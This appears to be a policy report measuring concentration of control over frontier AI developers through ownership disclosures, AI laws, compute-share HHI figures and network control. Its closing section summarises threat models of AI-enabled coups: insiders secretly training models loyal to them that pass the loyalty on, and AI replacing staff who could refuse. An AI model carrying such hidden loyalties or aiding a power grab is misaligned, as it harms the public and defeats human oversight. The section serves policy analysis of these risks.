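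### A check on private power, or more of it

Some people see the state as the only body strong enough to check a developer's founders. Shareholders can't outvote Elon Musk at SpaceX or Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, but a regulator can fine their companies or keep a model off the market. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the military, objecting to a supplier controlling lawful uses of technology the armed forces depend on. Hegseth was blunter, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. An elected government has a better claim to make military decisions than seven co-founders with a special share.

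Critics argue that such powers put private capability at the disposal of a few officials. CCIA, whose members sell technology to the government, warns that the September ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a potentially coercive tool. Anthropic says in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

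The facts of the Anthropic case favour the critics. The department could have bought from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. OpenAI agreed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement. The part that threatened the whole company was the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which wasn't needed to protect the military's freedom to choose its tools.

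Not every state power is a source of concentration. The Commission can stop sales of one model in one market, after a hearing, but the developer stays in charge of everything else. Hegseth's power reaches many developers at once. In January 2026 he ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so one official set the same condition for every developer that wanted the work. Recording such powers company by company would list him several times as a minor outside influence. He should also have his own row, listing every developer the condition applies to.

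## What companies must disclose and what stays hidden

An investor who acquires more than 5% of the voting shares in a listed American company generally has to report it, in many cases within five business days. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic but doesn't have to file this report, because its shares carry no ordinary vote. The rule comes from a 1968 law meant to warn shareholders about takeovers, and a holder without votes can't take a company over. Many gaps in American disclosure exist because lawmakers wrote the rules to protect investors, not to show who controls a technology.

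### Filings by listed companies and their investors

Anyone can read the filings below on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets.

| Filing | What it shows | Who files it | Usual delay | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration statement (Form S-1) | Accounts, share classes, large voting holders, main contracts | Companies selling shares to the public for the first time | Public at least 15 days before the company starts presenting the offering to investors | Holders' table can omit non-voting owners |
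| Proxy statement | Holders of over 5% of a voting class, and directors' shares | Listed American companies | Yearly | Foreign companies such as Alibaba are exempt |
| Schedules 13D and 13G | One holder's stake and, on 13D, its plans | Holders of over 5% of a voting class | Five business days, or 45 days after the quarter for many institutions and pre-listing holders | Non-voting shares |
| Form 13F | A manager's listed American stocks | Managers with at least $100 million of them | 45 days after the quarter | Private companies and clients' names |
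| Form N-PORT | A fund's holdings, including private shares | Mutual funds and most exchange-traded funds | 60 days after the quarter | Venture capital and hedge funds |
| Form D | Money raised, number of investors, names of directors and executives | Companies using the most common exemption for private share sales | 15 days after the first sale | Investors' names and the share price |

The registration statement is the most complete of these, but an early public version can leave out the most important number. On 1 June 2026, eleven days before its listing, SpaceX filed an amendment that left Elon Musk's share of the votes blank, and the next amendment supplied it.

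The 1 June version contains a clue about who controlled xAI, which did not have to publish a table of votes while it was private. SpaceX recast its past accounts to include xAI and the social network X, saying the companies were "under common control" when they merged. Common control is an accounting test, so SpaceX's use of it is separate evidence that Musk already controlled xAI.

Between yearly proxy statements, a listed company's directors and senior executives must report their own trades within two business days. Each of Anthropic's seven founders has only about 2.8% of the Class A shares, so a founder without a senior post could probably sell some without reporting it, unless the seven counted as a group.

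Form 13F will show which large managers bought Anthropic's shares, but reports on end-of-December holdings aren't due until mid-February 2027. Managers can ask the SEC to keep particular holdings confidential, and now file those requests electronically, according to PRIA's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025).

Form N-PORT is more useful before a company lists its shares. If a mutual fund owns shares in a private developer, the form shows how many it owns and their estimated value. Dividing the value by the number of shares gives a share price that the developer may never have published. In 2024 the SEC decided to make these holdings public every month instead of every quarter, but in February 2026 it proposed reversing much of that (SEC, 2026). According to a comparison on the legal news site Mondaq, funds would have 45 days to file instead of 30,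 and the public would see holdings only for every third month.

A proposal to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly would matter more for measuring control. The SEC (2026) took comments on it until 6 July. Amazon can convert Anthropic notes into shares at the end of each quarter, and Anthropic's next report would show the larger number of non-voting shares. For a conversion on 31 March, that report would be due in mid-May, or in mid-August if Anthropic chose half-yearly reports and had the same 45 days to file.

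The SEC's 2026 agenda also includes changes to the rules on proxies and executive pay disclosure (Business Law Today, 2026). Another proposal would let significantly more listed companies sell new shares using a shorter registration form (Ropes & Gray, 2026). A developer may therefore publish a prospectus as detailed as Anthropic's only once.

### What a private developer can keep to itself

A private American company generally doesn't have to publish its shareholders, accounts or contracts, and it can stay private at almost any size. The main limit is that a company with more than $10 million of assets must start reporting publicly once a class of its shares has 2,000 recorded holders, or 500 who aren't accredited investors (broadly, wealthy or professional ones). Staff who received their shares as pay don't count, and a fund usually counts as one holder however many clients it has.

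The SEC may also widen the definition of an accredited investor, according to ArentFox Schiff's *SEC Issues Statement on 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. More people could then invest in private companies, and fewer investors would count towards the limit of 500.

A Delaware company's charter is a public record that describes its share classes and their rights, but not who holds the shares. OpenAI has an unusual additional source, the tax return of the nonprofit that appoints its directors. American nonprofits generally file a public return each year that lists their directors and what they are paid. The return can arrive more than ten months after the year it covers, so the company's website is a better guide to who is on the board today.

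SEC staff can read OpenAI's confidential draft prospectus and ask for changes, but the public can't see the share classes, shareholders or accounts in it. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* that outsiders couldn't tell how many shares the company planned to sell or at what price. OpenAI said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company".

If OpenAI goes ahead with the listing, it will have to publish its earlier drafts, and comparing them could show what it changed after the SEC's questions. If it abandons the listing, the drafts can stay secret permanently. Researchers may not have long to read the public version before trading begins. Anthropic filed its public version on 26 October 2026, 24 days before its shares began trading.

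### Redacted contracts

A company must attach its material contracts to a registration statement, but since 2019 it has been allowed to redact some terms without asking the SEC first. The redacted terms must be immaterial and the kind the company treats as private. The company must mark each redaction, and SEC staff can demand the full text. Companies often redact prices and quantities.

Anyone measuring control should record a blacked-out term as "redacted", not "none". The hidden words in a termination clause, for example, may give the supplier a right to end the contract.

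Companies don't usually have to attach an ordinary supply agreement to their filings unless their business depends substantially on it. An attached agreement is therefore some evidence that the company depends on the supplier, although the company may have attached it for another reason, such as the supplier also being an investor.

### What SpaceX's prospectus left out

Four days after SpaceX listed, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-linked pension funds, complained to the SEC that the IPO filing had omitted important facts about xAI. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March. The filing didn't mention these departures or a March post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

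SOC's argument that SpaceX should have discussed whether xAI's assets had lost value is the weaker part of its complaint. When companies under common control merge, American accounting rules generally carry over the old book values, so the $250 billion price of xAI wouldn't have gone onto SpaceX's balance sheet. SpaceX would have had much less than that to write down. SOC owned no SpaceX stock and had criticised the company's governance before, although that doesn't make its facts wrong.

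The departures matter more for measuring control. Sam Altman's return to OpenAI showed that staff can overturn a decision about who runs a developer, and a lab that loses most of its founders may have fewer people able to resist its owner. SpaceX warned investors about "changes in personnel" in its AI business, but nobody could tell from that phrase that most of the founders had left.

The press had already reported the departures and the post, so leaving them out of the prospectus may not have misled the market. US securities law generally requires companies to include facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, but a fact can matter for control without meeting that test. The SEC declined to comment on the case. Anyone measuring control should spend an afternoon checking the prospectus against a list of recent departures.

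### Registers of beneficial owners

In the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, Congress ordered a register of American companies' owners, which was to cover anyone who owned at least 25% of a company or had substantial control over it. The register would never have covered the frontier developers. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the act exempted most listed companies and any company with more than 20 full-time employees, an American office and over $5 million in yearly receipts. The register could have been useful mainly for showing who owned the small companies through which people hold shares in developers.

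In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from reporting their beneficial owners, which cut the number of companies expected to report from about 32.6 million to about 20,000. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the exemption was permanent and that the department would delete what Americans had already filed.

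According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, only certain foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to report their beneficial owners, and they leave out any who are American. McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* adds that a foreign investment fund reports at most one person, who must be a non-American with substantial control. A Cayman Islands fund that only Americans control would therefore report no one.

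State records don't fill the gap, because most states collect the names of a corporation's directors or officers but not its shareholders. GAO recommended that the Treasury find ways to address the risks, mainly to help the police fight money laundering, but the Treasury disagreed. Researchers lost less than the police did because the federal register was never public.

The EU's registers used to be more open. In November 2022 its Court of Justice ruled that giving the whole public access violated people's rights to privacy and data protection. A 2024 directive guarantees access for people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists and academics, and EU countries had until July 2026 to adopt its main rules on access. The interest has to involve fighting money laundering, related crimes or terrorist financing, so someone who only wanted to know who controls an AI company might not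 qualify.

The UK register remains free and open to everyone. A company must name anyone who holds more than 25% of its shares or votes, and anyone who can appoint or remove most of its board. If OpenAI and Anthropic were British private companies, the second test should apply to the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, however many shares they held. Since November 2025 the UK has been phasing in identity checks, which should make false names less common.

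The UK register gives stakes as ranges, such as 25% to 50%, instead of exact figures. It also lets a British subsidiary name a listed parent as its controller, so tracing control of Google DeepMind's British company should lead to Alphabet but not to Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

### What the AI laws require

| Law | Owners | Compute | Internal use of models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
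| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | No | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No known duty | No known duty | Independent audits from 2028 may cover it |
| EU AI Act | No | Compute used to train each model, for regulators | Only indirectly, through risk assessments |

New York requires large developers to name some of their owners. Under the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year.

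If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, and everyone who did in the previous five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50%. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if there is a material change.

OpenAI will therefore have to name Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation and any other holder of 5% or more. Anthropic would have faced the same duty if it had stayed private, but it went public six weeks before the law takes effect. Nobody owns half of Anthropic's economic rights. Its founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, but the act doesn't define "interest", so the regulator will have to decide whether votes alone count. The same question applies to Musk, who has most of SpaceX's votes but perhaps less than half of its shares.

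The SEC's rules don't reveal every large owner of a listed company, which weakens the case for the higher threshold. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, for example, falls outside both the SEC's 5% rule and New York's, so Amazon's own accounts may become the main source on it. If OpenAI lists in 2027, its next statement to New York might not name any owners.

The public may not see the owners' names anyway. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state's regulator to publish a list of the developers that have filed, but doesn't clearly require it to publish their owners. The act exempts reports on safety incidents and internal use from the state's public-records law, but the exemption doesn't mention ownership statements. A journalist could therefore request one, though the developer might argue that it contained trade secrets.

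A developer that fails to file or to correct false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million of revenue. The attorney general may be able to seek up to $1 million more for a first violation if a court decides that the broader penalty for missing documents covers ownership statements. The state has opened registration, and its attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

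Registration reveals almost nothing about compute. New York and California define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents ran at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they could perform that many in:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.74 million × 1,979 trillion × 40%) = about 73,000 seconds, or 20 hours

EU rules require a provider to record how much compute it used to train each model and to give regulators the figure on request. The provider must also notify the Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ operations. But each figure covers the training of one model, not all the chips a developer uses, and the public has no right to see it.

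Internal use could matter as much as compute. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, which would make its unreleased models themselves a source of power. New York's confidential summaries cover the catastrophic risks of internal use, but developers don't have to report how many copies of a model they run internally or how much of their research the model does. Davis Polk explains that developers can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish if they describe the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

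### Proposals for new reporting

New York might not need another law to require more disclosure. Its AI office can already consider extra reporting requirements that help safety and transparency, and it could argue that a yearly compute total qualifies. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a legislative proposal for independent audits and possible limits on developers' computing resources. The state could hardly enforce such limits without measuring compute.

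States could also share what they collect. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that they pass confidential safety reports to each other through an existing platform for financial regulation. This would help officials more than researchers, but officials could publish totals without revealing any one company's figures.

Requiring a developer to name its owners would cost little, since every company already keeps a list of its shareholders. Cost was a stronger objection to the federal ownership register because it covered millions of small businesses. A rule that applied only to companies and funds that own more than 1% of a frontier developer would avoid nearly all of that burden.

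Publishing which chips are in which building could help an attacker, so security is a serious objection to it. That objection is much weaker for one rounded total per developer, especially since OpenAI already discloses its capacity in gigawatts. Trade secrecy is a good reason to hide prices, but a weaker reason to hide notice periods, which reveal a great deal about a supplier's power without revealing much about its costs.

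| Missing fact | Who could collect it | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large non-voting stakes in listed developers | SEC | Cost to investors |
| Public list of large owners of private developers | New York's Department of Financial Services | Trade secrets and investors' privacy |
| People behind funds and holding companies | U.S. Treasury | Cost to small businesses |
| Total compute each developer uses, and who owns it | US Commerce Department or European Commission | Trade secrets and data-centre security |
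| Notice periods in supply contracts | SEC | Trade secrets |
| Scale of internal use of unreleased models | AI regulators in New York and California | Trade secrets and security |
| Who has the final say on releasing a model | State AI regulators | Cost of updating the record |

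## Combining the measures into a figure for concentration

The simplest way to measure concentration is to add up the largest shares, which gives a concentration ratio. For the five biggest owners of AI compute, the ratio was 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But it would also be 71% if one company had 67% and the other four had 1% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) tells these cases apart by squaring each holder's percentage share (*s*) before adding:

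HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each holder's percentage share. It ranges from near 0, when there are many small holders, to 10,000, when there is only one. A company with a 67% share adds 4,489 points, while a company with 1% adds one point. Google owns about 25% of the compute. If the other four hyperscalers shared their 46% equally and everyone else's share were tiny, the HHI would be about 1,150. This is the minimum for those totals, because any uneven split of the 46% raises the sum of squares.

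Few people have a feel for a number like 1,150, so it helps to convert it:

Effective number of holders = 10,000 ÷ HHI

This is the same HHI that 8.7 equal holders would produce, though the real number of owners is far larger.

### Thresholds from merger law

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. A market of five equal companies has an HHI of 2,000, and a market of six has 1,667. A merger between companies with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* points. The authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged company a share of more than 30%. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

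These guidelines date from 2023 and still shaped merger reviews in July 2026, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). From 2010 until 2023, the threshold for "highly concentrated" was 2,500, so a market at 2,200 changed category even if no company's market share changed.

The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a merger as unlikely to cause harm if the HHI afterwards is below 1,000, or if it is between 1,000 and 2,000 and has risen by less than 250, according to Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*. The final version may use different numbers. It applies to mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

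All these thresholds come from work on product markets, where the main worry is that a merger will hurt customers. They give strange results for chips. If Google, the biggest owner of AI compute, bought CoreWeave, the biggest neocloud, it would own about 29% of the world's total and the HHI would rise by about 210 points to roughly 1,470. Yet the deal would fall just short of both American tests and stay within the draft European limits.

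Instead of these shares, a competition authority would use shares of a market such as rented compute, which excludes Meta because Meta has no cloud business. The HHI thresholds are useful for comparing AI with other industries, but an HHI below 1,800 doesn't mean that control is safely spread, because that threshold wasn't chosen as the point at which too few people can decide whether to release a dangerous model.

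### The HHI for chip owners

Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Microsoft just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon roughly 2.5 million and Oracle just over 1 million. The table uses 3.45 million for Microsoft and 1.05 million for Oracle. Tesla's September 2025 figure is from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The world total is about 20 million.

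| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share | Points in the HHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 4.98 | 24.9% | 620 |
| Microsoft | 3.45 | 17.3% | 298 |
| Amazon | 2.50 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.31 | 11.6% | 133 |
| Oracle | 1.05 | 5.3% | 28 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Tesla | 0.12 | 0.6% | Under 1 |

These eight companies own 79% of the compute and contribute about 1,260 points. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, and the other 16% belongs to owners without a published breakdown.

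Unlisted owners can add only a limited amount to the concentration figure. If their shares total *U* and none exceeds *m*, the squares of their shares add up to at most *m* × *U*. CoreWeave's 4.3% is a sensible value for *m*, because the company has cited an estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. With *U* at 16%, the unlisted owners add at most 4.3 × 16, or about 69 points.

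| Assumption about the remaining 21% | HHI | Effective number of owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the owners are tiny | 1,260 | 7.9 |
| China counts as one owner, the rest are tiny | 1,290 | 7.8 |
| China counts as one, no other owner is bigger than CoreWeave | Up to 1,360 | 7.4 |
| China counts as one and has 13% after smuggling, the rest are tiny | 1,430 | 7.0 |
| China counts as one, and one company owns all the rest | 1,550 | 6.5 |
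| A single company owns the whole 21% | 1,700 | 5.9 |

The last two rows are unrealistic, but they show that no division of the unknown chips raises the HHI to 1,800. An error in Google's figure could change the HHI more than any plausible assumption about the small owners. With everyone else's holdings fixed, the HHI runs from about 1,180 to 1,370 across the 90% range for Google's chips.

The shares also go out of date quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it triples again in 2026, two-thirds of the compute at the end of the year will be in chips the table doesn't cover.

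### The same chips by user

OpenAI accounted for an estimated 28% of the compute that the five American developers were using at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind for 26%, Anthropic for 19%, Meta's lab for 16% and SpaceXAI for 10%. These shares give an HHI of about 2,220, the same as for 4.5 developers with equal shares.

This calculation leaves out all but five users of AI chips, so it doesn't establish that use is much more concentrated than ownership. Five holders always score at least 2,000, which is above the American threshold, however they divide the total.

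The alternative is to divide by all the AI compute running in the world. Epoch AI puts that at about 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take three months to install. OpenAI's share is then 11%, and the five developers together contribute about 330 points. Other users have the remaining 62%. If none of them uses more than OpenAI, the same bound as in the previous calculation gives a maximum of about 1,000. If chips take six months to install, the total falls to 12 million and the range is 580 to 1,290.

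Measured against the whole world, then, use is probably less concentrated than ownership.

### Revenue, usage and a count of developers

Concentration is much higher when measured by revenue. According to Epoch AI's data, China's six leading AI firms together earn $10 from AI for every $100 that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn. If OpenAI and Anthropic earn the same amount, each has 45.5% of the eight firms' AI revenue and the HHI is about 4,150. An unequal split between the two raises the HHI, to about 4,600 if one earns twice as much as the other.

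The revenue-based HHI leaves out Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from their other sales. If Google earned as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic each did, adding it would cut the HHI to about 2,940. Any revenue-based figure should therefore list the companies it includes.

Usage is even harder to convert into an HHI. OpenAI serves around a billion people, according to Epoch AI, but many people use more than one assistant, so developers' shares of users can add up to more than 100%. If ten people all use ChatGPT and six of them also use Gemini, the shares are 100% and 60%. Squaring and adding these gives 13,600, which is above the HHI's maximum of 10,000. Shares of messages or of processed text would add up to 100%, but developers don't publish comparable counts. The compute each developer uses to serve customers might be a substitute. At OpenAI, this was about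 half of the company's total compute in 2025, or roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents, and the same split for the other four developers would allow a rough calculation.

When shares are hard to measure, the Department of Justice may count the significant competitors instead. For AI, the count depends on how far a developer can trail the leaders and still be included. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, though they lagged further in cyber capabilities. A three-month limit would therefore exclude developers that release only open-weight models. A looser limit that admitted all six leading Chinese firms would give 11 developers and an HHI of 909 if each were given an equal share. Epoch AI also judged in May that Google DeepMind looked behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, where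 a model writes and tests software largely on its own. Counting only the leaders in that field would have given two developers and an HHI of 5,000.

| Measure | Holders included | HHI | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute owned, end of 2025 | Every owner in the world | 1,260 to 1,550 | 6.5 to 7.9 |
| Compute used, end of 2025 | Every user in the world, with 16 million running | 330 to 1,000 | 10 to 31 |
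| Compute used, end of 2025 | Five American developers | 2,220 | 4.5 |
| AI revenue, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and six Chinese firms | At least 4,150 | At most 2.4 |
| Developers near the frontier, 2026 | Two to eleven, counted equally | 909 to 5,000 | 2 to 11 |

Which row to use depends on the risk being assessed. Ownership shows who could withdraw chips from others, and the five developers' use shows how evenly they could compete to train the next model. For a capability that is dangerous as soon as anyone releases it, the simple count is better, because a small developer can release a model as easily as a large one.

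### Common ownership

The HHI treats every company as independent, but the same fund managers hold shares in Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company whose main shareholders also own its rivals may have less reason to compete hard. Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a modified HHI in 2000 that allows for this. It starts by estimating how much weight company A gives to company B's profits:

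Weight = sum of (each holder's votes in A × stake in B) ÷ sum of (each holder's votes in A × stake in A)

A weight of 0 means that A ignores B's profits, and a weight of 1 means that A values them as much as its own. The modified index adds (A's share × B's share × weight) to the HHI twice, once using the weight A puts on B's profits and once using the weight B puts on A's.

Suppose three fund managers each own 6% of all four companies, the founders own nothing in each other's companies, and the remaining shareholders have tiny stakes. The 6% is a round number for the example, but the founders' votes and stakes are approximate figures from the companies' proxy statements.

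| Company | Founders' votes | Founders' economic rights | Weight on a rival's profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 61% | 13% | 0.06 |
| Alphabet | 52% | 6% | 0.26 |
| Amazon | 9% | 9% | 0.57 |
| Microsoft | None | None | 1.00 |

The formula implies that three managers with a combined 18% of Microsoft's shares lead the company to give Amazon's profits as much weight as its own, which is hard to believe. It produces this result because it gives almost no influence to the small shareholders who own the other 82%. Meta's weight may also be too high. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so a stricter version of the method would ignore the managers' votes and give a weight of zero.

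Evidence that common ownership changes companies' behaviour is mixed. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that it had raised American air fares by 3% to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline evidence in 2022 and concluded that the link with fares came from the market shares in the formula, not from who owned the companies.

The method works better for Google's stake in Anthropic because nobody has to guess what fund managers want. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so a dollar of profit at Anthropic is worth about 13 cents to Google. Anthropic owns no part of Google, and Google has no ordinary vote at Anthropic, so the weight in the other direction is zero. Using the two developers' shares of the five-developer compute total, the stake adds:

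25.8 × 19.4 × 0.134 = about 67 points

A full merger of Google and Anthropic would add about 1,000 points. Google's stake in Anthropic gives it a mild reason to want Anthropic to do well, but on this measure the two are still mostly separate competitors. Google's stake in SpaceX would add about 2.6 points for each percentage point of SpaceX that Google owns.

### Network control

Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston measured the concentration of corporate control in *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011). They started with 43,060 transnational companies in a 2007 database and followed ownership links in both directions, which produced a network of about 600,000 companies and shareholders. They measured a company's value by its revenue, and a holder's control by the value of the companies it could influence, directly or through other companies. 737 holders had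 80% of the control over the value of all the transnational companies. A core of 147 companies that largely owned one another had nearly 40%, and about three-quarters of the core companies were financial.

The usual criticism is that many of those financial companies were fund managers investing clients' money. One of the study's three models assigns control according to a holder's size relative to the other holders. If three managers each had 6% of Microsoft and everybody else had tiny stakes, the model would give each manager a third of the control. That would attribute almost 6% of the world's AI compute to each manager through Microsoft alone. In practice, managers rarely try to run companies, and American rules require a longer ownership report from large holders who do. The managers' votes could still decide a contested election at Microsoft, so a measurer should list them as potential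 swing voters, not controllers.

Tracing majorities avoids much of this problem. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, where founders have most of the votes, owned about 39% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Four people (Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk) therefore had voting control over that share. Lowering the threshold to 20% of the votes would add Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison, who owns roughly 40% of the company, and bring the total to about 44%.

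The figure depends heavily on whether Page and Brin vote together. Chambers explains that American merger-filing rules define control as half of the votes or the right to choose half of the directors. Neither Page nor Brin passes that test alone. If they are counted separately, Alphabet is excluded, the total falls from 39% to 14%, and only Musk and Zuckerberg are in control.

Following the network leaves the HHI for the five developers themselves at 2,220, because no person or body controls more than one of them. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust each choose most of their developer's board, and founders control the other three developers. The chains of control are also short, unlike those in the 2011 study, where dispersed shareholding led many chains to banks and fund managers. Before 2026, anyone tracing the network would have had to guess at much of it, because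 SpaceX and Anthropic first published detailed ownership figures when they prepared to go public.

### One index or a table of measures

A single index is attractive because legislators can write it into law as a trigger and the public can follow it from year to year. HHI thresholds, used in merger law since 1982, give companies some idea in advance of which deals the authorities will challenge. The makers of an index also have to publish their weights, whereas readers of a table can each emphasise whichever row suits them.

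A combined index makes sense only if low concentration in one part can offset high concentration in another, and with sources of control it often can't. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues for examining the whole chain of chips, cloud contracts, models and access to users, because several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. If there are many developers but only one indispensable supplier, an average could show moderate concentration even though that supplier could stop them all. Marciniak reviews the evidence without attempting a single measure.

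Averaging can also hide one person's decisive vote. Suppose an index scores each developer from 0 to 100 on three measures: the largest holder's power over shareholder votes, the developer's share of the five-developer compute total, and the share of its compute that it rents. SpaceXAI would score 100 on the first because Musk holds a majority of votes at its parent, 10 on the second and about 11 on the third, for an average of about 40. A hypothetical developer that scored 40 on every measure would have the same average, even though no shareholder could decide a vote alone.

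Makers of indices often use a geometric mean to stop a high score on one measure from making up for low scores on the others. Here that makes things worse:

(100 × 10 × 11)^(1/3) = about 22

SpaceXAI would now appear much less concentrated than the imaginary developer. Taking the highest score instead would put SpaceXAI at 100, but Meta's lab and any other developer with a majority holder would also get 100, so readers could learn little else about them from the index.

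A table measures control of AI better than a single figure. It can list an HHI for each kind of share, with its range and denominator, next to a column that names anyone who can decide alone. If a law needs one number as a trigger, legislators can take it from a single column, such as the share of the five developers' compute used by labs where one person has most of the shareholder votes. At the end of 2025 that share was about 26%, from Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, or 52% if Page and Brin count as one voter.

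## Signs that could show dangerous concentration early

Concentration is dangerous when one person or a small group could use the most capable AI systems to seize power or do lasting harm, and nobody else could stop them in time. This depends on what the systems can do, who can give them orders, and who could still refuse or intervene. A founder with every vote at a developer two years behind its rivals wouldn't fit the definition, but a head of security who owns no shares might if they alone had access to the world's best hacking model.

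### Coups and gradual loss of influence

Taking over a country normally requires many helpers, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the helpers' work. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law. Insiders could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that model might pass the loyalty on to models it helps build. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

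OpenAI's staff helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 by threatening to leave, which worked because OpenAI couldn't do research without them. If AI did most of the research, a threat to leave would be much less effective, whichever side the staff were on.

The argument that AI could enable a coup holds only if AI can replace nearly everyone whose refusal would matter, and if the group attempting it stays ahead long enough to use its advantage. A government with access to similar models from other developers would be much harder to overthrow.

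*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise without anyone plotting to seize power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. Pay has long made up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies have to please people who earn and spend. Governments that depend on taxes have a reason to listen to taxpayers. If AI does the work instead, companies and governments have less reason to serve people, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

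People who lose influence in one area could also lose it in others. Companies that grew rich from AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion. The state could protect people's incomes by redistributing the gains, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. They might stay prosperous but lose their influence or, in the worst case, struggle to meet basic needs.

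The risks of a coup and of gradual disempowerment need to be measured differently. A coup should be harder if several developers have equally good models and different people in charge, so a low HHI is some reassurance about coups. It is almost no reassurance about gradual disempowerment, which could happen even with a hundred developers because competition pushes each company to replace its workers.

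### Why concentration isn't the same as catastrophe

Controlling an AI developer falls far short of controlling a country. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe isn't evidence for the remaining steps. For example, handing decisions to AI doesn't permanently disempower anyone as long as people can take those decisions back. By the same reasoning, anyone who finds that one person controls a developer still has to explain what that person could do with its models, why nobody would intervene, and why the damage would last.

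*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Chip factories and data centres need working power grids, suppliers and paying customers, so serious social disruption could slow AI down before people lost control of it.

Cheaper models also catch up with the frontier. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind it, and Epoch AI compares the gap in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A group planning to exploit an exclusive capability might therefore have only a few months to do so.

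That window could be longer for some abilities. Using a standard model of how training improves performance, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute, so a rich developer could stay far more reliable on long tasks. The four-month figure also compares open models only with released ones, so a developer's true lead is longer if it has something much better in-house.

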